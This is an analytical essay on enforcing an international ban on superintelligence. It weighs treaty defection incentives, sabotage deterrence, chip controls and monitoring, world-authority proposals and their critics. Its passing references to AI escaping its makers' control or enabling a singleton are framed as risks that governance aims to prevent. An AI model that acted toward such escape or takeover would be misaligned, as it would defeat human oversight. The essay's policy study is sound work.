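| Chance of disaster, as the defector sees it | Chance of stopping it needed if D = G | Chance needed if D = 10G |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 89% | 80% |
| 10% | 88% | None |
| 25% | 82% | None |
| 40% | 64% | None |
| 50% | None | None |

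Fear of disaster can deter a government even without enforcement, but moderate fear deters surprisingly little. If the disaster would be as bad as success would be good (D = G), a government that sees a one in four chance of disaster is almost as tempted as one that sees none. It would be far less tempted if it thought the disaster would be ten times as bad as success would be good.

Estimates of r exist, but none come from governments. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They also quote estimates of 20 per cent from Bengio and 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei. Whether risks of this size would deter a government depends on D. A leader who thinks extinction would be far worse than any victory would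 be good should already want to hold back, but one who compares extinction with defeat by a rival may not.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that r is close to one. In its view, people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and leaders who understood that the project was suicidal would keep the treaty and help enforce it. This follows if leaders do come to see the project as suicidal, but the page concedes that some may not.

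When governments disagree about the danger, the least worried one has the most reason to cheat. The worried ones have more reason to stop it, since they expect to die if it finishes the experiment. This makes their threats more believable, and the website suggests that even a sceptical leader would not want to test an alliance of the major powers. That argument is convincing if the sceptic runs a small country, but much weaker if the sceptic runs one of the major powers.

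Beliefs about the risk can also change after a ban begins. If D is ten times G and safety research cuts the perceived risk from 10 per cent to 5, the required chance of stopping a defector rises from zero to 80 per cent. Partial progress on safety could therefore make the ban harder to maintain, even though a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe would still be a good reason for a ban.

### The draft treaty's answer

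Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both the United States and China stopped but let other countries continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect that the two powers together could bring in almost every other country.

Other countries could later join the two on the executive council. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware.

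Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take protective action on its own, against another member or an outsider, without the council's prior approval. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions for ending the operation, and stop once it had removed the threat. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

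This avoids the deadlock that protected Syria in the Security Council, but it leaves the decision to attack to whichever government is most alarmed and reviews it only afterward. Because the coalition's council needs consensus, the United States or China could block any finding that its own attack had been unjustified. The promise not to retaliate would bind only members, so a country that never signed would keep its ordinary right to defend itself.

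The draft's supporters offer hesitant countries rewards as well as threats. In an online essay on non-members, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that members share their data centres for useful applications, and that richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would also refuse to import AI services from outside the coalition. Otherwise, companies that ignored the rules could undercut those that followed them, and companies in member states would lobby their governments to leave.

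Leaving the coalition would be much harder than leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left after giving notice. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to ship its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the council approved, or disable them under supervision. MIRI's *Summary* describes the aim as ensuring that a departing state cannot pursue superintelligence. A state that tried to do so after leaving would still be open to attack. These rules would give the coalition plenty of warning if a departing state followed them, but a government that wanted superintelligence badly enough to leave would probably keep the chips.

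### Chips as a lever

The draft would deny AI chips to any country that stayed outside. Just as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate their own markets, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. MIRI describes China's progress towards its own supply chain as slow. It argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, and inspections of members' data centres would stop them from renting replacements over the internet.

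Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would do a lot to keep a country from starting a training run, but almost nothing to interrupt one on chips it already owned. Export controls therefore work best when they lengthen the breakout time long before anyone defects. In the first table, a state with 10,000 chips needs a hundred times as long as one with a million.

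The two leading powers are much less exposed than other countries. China makes some AI chips of its own, and the restrictions it already faces have not persuaded it to stop. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of secure AI chips found that, as of April 2025, no country had a complete supply chain for the most advanced ones. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle cut off the United States, but this is hard to imagine because all three rely on it for their defence.

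### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think that states will stop one another's projects whether or not they have signed an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. They might begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres. Since every state could expect this, none would try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a similar arrangement may develop by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

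Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's projects are easy targets. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. They propose fully autonomous AI research by a huge number of AI systems as an example of what should provoke an attack.

Critics doubt that a rival would recognise that moment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* questions whether great powers would identify the critical threshold before it was too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can keep taking small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. By the time a rival sees AI doing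 all the research, it may have almost no time left.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. A developer whose training run was corrupted could return to an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, and both kept going. A few games are weak evidence, but their results are consistent with the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

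The most damaging objection is that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If they are right, the state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is still useful, because a state that ignored it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This is true, but it means the threat would slow a determined state rather than deter it.

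A threat that relies on sabotage might also become more dangerous as AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better AI made projects very hard to hack or otherwise disrupt in secret, only the threat of missiles would be left. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford is sceptical of the whole idea.

The two approaches overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest. The draft treaty also depends on the threat of cyberattacks and air strikes, while Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to develop into a system of inspections and enforceable agreements. They differ mainly in where states would draw the line. MIRI would draw it at chip production and the concentration of compute, which outsiders can observe long before anyone approaches superintelligence. This is the stronger position because it gives a government time to check its evidence before attacking,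 although it also requires everyone to give up much AI that might have been harmless.

### Watching in real time

Aarne and Petrie look for stability in faster detection. They propose sealing a secure processor into a tamper-proof case with each AI chip, to report on the chip's work or block what is forbidden. Their model has two powers that have agreed to avoid dangerous work. If one defects and the other notices, both race. Let w be the first defector's chance of winning, r the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and v the value of winning, where keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. Neither side gains by defecting if

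v(1 − r)w < 1

With v = 1.5 and r = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as a state that defects first has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning (w). The table gives the limit on w for other values of v and r.

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 89% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 44% |

(If r is greater than 1 − 1/v, even certain victory is not worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/v, but that agrees with their own inequality only when v is 2.)

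Fast detection keeps w close to 50 per cent, because the other side can start racing almost at once. Aarne and Petrie argue that with near-real-time monitoring, a defector could succeed only by winning within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a similar case for inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, and compares hiding a training run to taking off in a plane without air traffic control noticing.

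This argument is good, but it relies heavily on v being modest. In the bottom row of the table, every limit is below 50 per cent, so a state would rather race even if defecting gave it no head start. Aarne and Petrie say that v would be between 2 and 10 for a government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They also treat defeat by a rival as being as bad as extinction, but admit that most governments would prefer defeat, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than their model implies.

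Monitoring of this kind covers only chips that carry the device. A government could report that some were lost in transit and install them at a secret site. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a regularly renewed licence, so that missing ones would stop working. They are more cautious about chips that enforce the rules by themselves. If one country found a way around the lock, it could race while its rivals' chips still restricted them, and its chance of winning would be much higher than under monitoring alone.

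### If the defector is Washington or Beijing

Suppose the United States secretly began a forbidden run and Chinese intelligence found out. The council could not order an inspection or declare a violation, because the United States would veto both. China could still act under the protective-action rules. A cyberattack might delay the run, but bombing a data centre in Texas could start a nuclear war. The American government would know that China understood this risk, so it would have good reason to doubt a Chinese threat to bomb. An American threat to bomb a data centre in China would be hard to believe for the same reason. Sabotage without a treaty would have the same problem, since its final step is also an attack on a nuclear power.

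China's most believable response would be to leave the agreement and race. MIRI acknowledges that members with their own chips may do this if they are not sure they can stop a rogue project. Aarne and Petrie's model describes this situation better than the one-shot condition does, because nobody stops the defector and its rival can only try to beat it. Whether the agreement held would then depend on how much of a head start the defector could get, how badly it wanted to win and how much it feared a race. Good monitoring can reduce the head start to days, but it does not change the other two factors.

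Governments could also prepare ways to stop each other without an attack. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside data centres that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the hardware. The draft includes none of these. Any of them would raise q far more than a threat of air strikes, because using them would kill nobody. But a shutdown switch could be hacked, or used for blackmail in a quarrel over Taiwan, and neither country has shown any willingness to give the other such control over its AI industry.

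A different approach is to make victory less decisive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want countries to become resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, without trying to restrict progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Others doubt that a single breakthrough would settle the contest. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* expects a long competition to spread AI through the economy, and an article in Lawfare argues that the competition has no finish line.

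If they are right about military and economic power, G is smaller than most of this debate assumes. A state that cheated would still have to deal with its rivals afterwards, so the threat of later punishment would again deter cheating. But the speed of recent progress makes that hard to rely on. Even states that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have little protection from an experiment that its own makers could not control.

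## Would a single authority do better?

A coalition would struggle to stop the United States or China, so an authority above both seems like the obvious remedy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological progress continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and governing states. By devastation he means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than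 half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's next premise is that states may have strong reasons to do the dangerous thing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 a test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 that American scientists expected, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, would have done if they had seen a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would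 get the bomb first. In a note he adds that a race to superintelligence could put the leading developer in a similar position.

Bostrom then considers four remedies. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though he accepts that giving up some especially dangerous research can make sense. Changing what people want would help only a little. Surveillance could stop individuals, and he imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone around the neck, at a cost of less than 1 per cent of world output. But a state that watches all its citizens could still do the dangerous thing itself. Restraining states would require global governance strong enough to hold them to an agreement even when they badly want to break it.

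Bostrom writes that under strong governance the solution "becomes trivial", because the authority forbids the dangerous act. This is true only because he defines strong governance as the capacity to solve such problems reliably. His argument doesn't show that any authority people could build would have that capacity.

Bostrom's main historical evidence is the failure to abolish nuclear weapons. The superpowers lived for decades with the threat of annihilation, and the world spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, yet governments achieved only limited disarmament. This suggests that sovereign states can leave a terrible danger in place for decades. But many governments believed that nuclear weapons prevented war, so abolition was not a goal they all shared. Bostrom also mentions in a note that the ozone treaty succeeded.

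He doubts that governments can wait until a danger is obvious and then negotiate, since talks can take decades and there may be much less time. That is a good reason to start early, but it is at least as strong an objection to a world authority, which would presumably take longer to set up than a coalition.

Bostrom says his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against a single authority, and that he barely discusses the drawbacks because they are already well known. People who cite the paper as a case for world government therefore claim more than he did.

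### What would count as central?

The claim that only central control can work is weaker if self-enforcing rules count as central control, and stronger if it requires a single governing body. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says that a singleton could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and a moral code that enforced itself might too. If people who followed the code treated one another better than they treated outsiders, the outsiders might eventually find it in their interest to adopt it. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked in much this way. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also says that a singleton could be a set of global norms that included effective provisions for enforcing them.

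On this reading, a coalition that reliably enforced an AI ban would itself be a singleton, or at least a narrow one, since it would govern only one activity. The claim that only a singleton can enforce the ban is then nearly true by definition, so no evidence could count against it, and it gives no reason to prefer a world government to a treaty.

A ban can work even when no single body or state can compel every other, including the most powerful. The ozone treaty ended nearly all CFC production without such an authority. But CFCs were arguably easy to give up, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous germ weapons programme under a treaty that nobody could enforce. A single authority might therefore still be necessary to ban things that powerful states badly want.

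Even there, the failure of a treaty supports central control only if someone could have created a central authority that would have done better. Nobody has ever been able to compel every state, so we can compare the record of coalitions only with a guess about how a controller would have performed. The closest thing to evidence is what happened when governments considered creating such an authority.

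### The plan of 1946

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises seven proposals for controlling nuclear technology internationally, made between July 1944 and June 1946. The most ambitious began with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, completed in March 1946. According to the online history *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the report concluded that ordinary inspections would not be enough and that an international Atomic Development Authority should control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards.

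The report also recommended spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that if a government seized any, the others would have warning and plants of their own. Even this very centralised scheme relied in the end on states responding to one another.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a version of the plan to the UN. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005). He had added a demand that violators be certain to face punishment, and he insisted that no state be able to use a veto to escape it.

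The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first ban and destroy atomic bombs, and that the veto stay. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear majority decisions, since the United States and its friends had most of the votes in the early UN. Stalin was already building a bomb, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project, and would probably have wanted one whatever the terms. Negotiations continued without success until the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949.

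Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical" (quoted in *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). Support for a world authority today could be cynical too, because a government can endorse one without giving anything up if it knows that its rival will refuse.

The Baruch Plan failed before its proposed international authority could be tested. Any similar plan for AI would face two of the same problems. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would control the authority, and each wanted the other to disarm first. The second problem was that the plan had no credible way to punish a great power. Removing the veto would have made it easier to condemn either country, but enforcing the verdict would still have meant war.

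Governments later accepted weaker arrangements than the Baruch Plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own the world's supply. In the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the two superpowers capped some of their nuclear forces and monitored each other with satellites and other intelligence. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits SALT with helping to slow the arms race, though the agreements fell far short of disarmament. Stalin might have rejected a weaker agreement too, so it would be unfair to blame the Baruch Plan for the years without one. Still, the agreements that did constrain the superpowers left both of them sovereign.

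### A dominant state

A single superpower strong enough to impose a ban on everyone else would also serve Bostrom's purposes. The United States came closest to this between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that it threaten the Soviet Union with war unless the Soviets accepted international control. The United States never tried this. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

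No state today has enough power to enforce a ban on dangerous AI experiments everywhere. Either of the two leading countries could impose a ban on most of the world, but not on the other. One of them might gain the necessary power by building superintelligence first, and Bostrom considers an AI breakthrough a plausible route to a singleton, a single decision-making authority over the whole world. But that country would first have to run the kind of experiment the ban is meant to prevent.

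If a single dominant state enforced the ban, nobody could make it obey the ban itself. It could exempt its own laboratories, or mistake a permitted data centre for a forbidden one and bomb it. The United States was far from controlling the world in 2003, yet no other country could stop it from invading Iraq on mistaken intelligence.

### One laboratory for everyone

Some researchers would centralise the dangerous work instead of banning it everywhere. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They suggest banning all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

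The laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. It would build stronger ones only if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would have no internet connection and require strict background checks. Member states would share the benefits. Singapore is one possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

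The proposal is less centralised than it sounds, because governments would enforce the ban on their own territory through cloud-computing companies, check one another's compliance and deny chips to countries that refused to join. A coalition would have to do the same things, and having a laboratory in Singapore would not make them easier. *Taking control* (2023) gives the consortium itself the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally, but a research institute would need its members' police and armies to do this. Hausenloy and colleagues expect national bans in the United States and a few other countries to come first, and they explicitly leave aside whether the plan is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it.

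A shared laboratory could still make a ban easier to accept. Countries that gave up their own projects would keep some access to the results, and their scientists would have somewhere to work. Theft would be a serious danger, however. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which Hausenloy and colleagues cite as proof that a large project, with about 130,000 employees at its peak, can keep its secrets. They do warn that leaked methods for making small models safer could make the largest ones more powerful.

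Forethought, a research organisation, has developed a version designed to appeal to the US government. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the example of the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

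The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone and to block any decision. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could not make them alone. The other founders would have 15 per cent between them, bringing the founders' total to 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision if they all agreed.

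Forethought proposes several checks on the controller, meant to stop the American government from seizing the project once it succeeds. Only half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would also encrypt each model's parameters and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could use the model unless six of them agreed.

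The plan leaves China out of the founding group because Forethought presumes that Washington would refuse to include it, but China could join later. A country that stayed outside and stopped its own advanced training would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that continued training would lose all AI-related trade with members. Beijing would have to trust a promise from a project dominated by its main rival, much as Moscow would have had to in 1946. Forethought acknowledges that its plan is less likely to include China than one led by the UN, and that this could lead to a race or a conflict.

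The project would also do training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, in exchange for a lead large enough to allow pauses at critical moments. Because the project would run the dangerous experiments under better supervision, the plan would not satisfy anyone who thinks nobody should run them yet. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and the series unfinished.

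### If the authority goes wrong

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that if AI advances fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having voted for one. Its draft treaty is therefore temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The deadline would help only if the members could still overrule the project by then.

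Today, other countries limit the damage when one state is badly governed. Bostrom points out that such a state may lose ground to its rivals, its people may emigrate, and reformers can cite better-run countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and might last forever if its surveillance were good enough to prevent any challenge.

How long the authority lasts can matter more than how well it behaves in a typical year. If the chance of disaster is r in each year, the total chance over T years is

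1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

Suppose a coalition leaves a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic violation, and an authority that could compel everyone would cut the yearly chance of disaster to 0.3 per cent, including the chance that a tyrant captures it. Over ten years, the chance of disaster is 9.6 per cent under the coalition and 3 per cent under the authority. But suppose researchers learn in those ten years how to build such AI safely, which ends the coalition's risk, and nobody can dismiss the authority afterwards. If the authority's yearly risk stays the same, its total risk passes the coalition's after 34 years and reaches 26 per cent after a century.

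These numbers are invented, and they are based on the assumption that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse should tolerate the authority for longer. Still, people who want such an authority for an emergency need a convincing way to get rid of it, and an authority that could overrule every state could also overrule an attempt to dissolve it.

An oppressive authority might create some of the danger it was set up to prevent. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Ćirković would rather start by mapping which technologies are dangerous,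 so that governments could restrict only those.

### Critics of stronger control

The economist Robin Hanson answered Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objected that a paper looking for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he had not seen data showing such a trend. And he worried that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, because equally extreme and unlikely stories can also support less government.

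Hanson's point about data is a good reply to the fear that anyone might soon build a doomsday weapon in a garage. It is a weaker reply to fears of a race between states or large companies, which have for decades had the means to do enormous damage. His broader complaint is fair, and Bostrom partly concedes it by leaving the drawbacks out of his paper.

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, agrees with Bostrom about what control would require but sees this as a reason to oppose it. In the Hoover Institution interview *Apocalypse Now* (2024), he argued that to stop people from programming dangerous AI, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He thinks people should fear a world state more than a technological catastrophe because hardly anyone is on guard against a world state. He says a would-be world ruler, whom he identifies with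 the Antichrist of Christian prophecy, would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety.

*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Thiel developed this view in a July 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe. Thiel and Wolfe portray AI safety researchers and climate activists as unwitting helpers of such a ruler, because worldwide treaties and AI moratoriums would create the institutions he needs. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel is condemning the same people who want to regulate his investments, and that his theory leaves no room to discuss any particular rule on its merits. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully but does not refute it.

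Thiel's argument is weakest in its step from a treaty to a world state. Almost every country has belonged to the chemical weapons ban and the ozone treaty for decades, and neither treaty has come close to becoming a world government. His argument requires that only a world state could enforce a ban. If a coalition could enforce one by tracking a few thousand large chip clusters, nobody would have to monitor every keystroke. His warning becomes more serious if compute requirements fall so far that governments begin policing small clusters and private research, because that would take far more surveillance.

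Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the whole strategy of non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand whatever AI does, for example by fixing software flaws faster and improving defences against epidemics. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call non-proliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later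 be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

The argument for resilience is strong when the concern is misuse of AI that many people already have. Better defences help against any attacker, they do not require Chinese or American consent, and nobody can turn them into a tyranny. They would also give a coalition more time if its ban began to fail. But the case for relying on resilience alone depends on how dangerous the worst experiment could be. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Anyone who thinks such a system is possible, and that its makers might lose control of it, would want to prevent the experiment as well as prepare for its effects.

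### Central inspectors, many enforcers

A coalition can assign inspections to one body and leave punishment to its members, without creating a single controller. The inspectorate could publish its findings without any government's permission. If somebody bribed or misled the inspectors, governments could check the findings against their own intelligence and refuse to act. Mistakes would be much harder to correct if the inspectorate also commanded the only army.

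The same principle can limit the inspectors' power to spy. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that work only when several independent parties consent and that show each official only what the job requires. Forethought's divided model parameters are a similar safeguard.

A coalition that shares control must choose how many members have to agree to each kind of decision. Suppose that each of Forethought's nine founding countries has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a reckless government, independently of the others. The chance that at least six do, which is enough to unlock a model, is about 1 in 16,000. The chance that at least four do, which is enough to block a legitimate use, is 0.8 per cent. But if any one founder could shut down the data centres alone, the chance that at least one reckless government could do so would be 61 per cent. A needless shutdown does far less harm than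 a stolen superintelligence, so it makes sense to require fewer countries to stop the work than to start it. Requiring two or three to agree to a shutdown would still prevent one angry government from using the threat of it as blackmail.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because the founders are not independent. The other eight are all allies or close partners of the United States, and most rely on it for their defence, so Washington might pressure several at once. Giving China and a few non-aligned countries a share of the keys would make the safeguard more reliable but the project harder to agree on, since Washington would have to give its main rival a say in when it could use the most powerful AI in the world.
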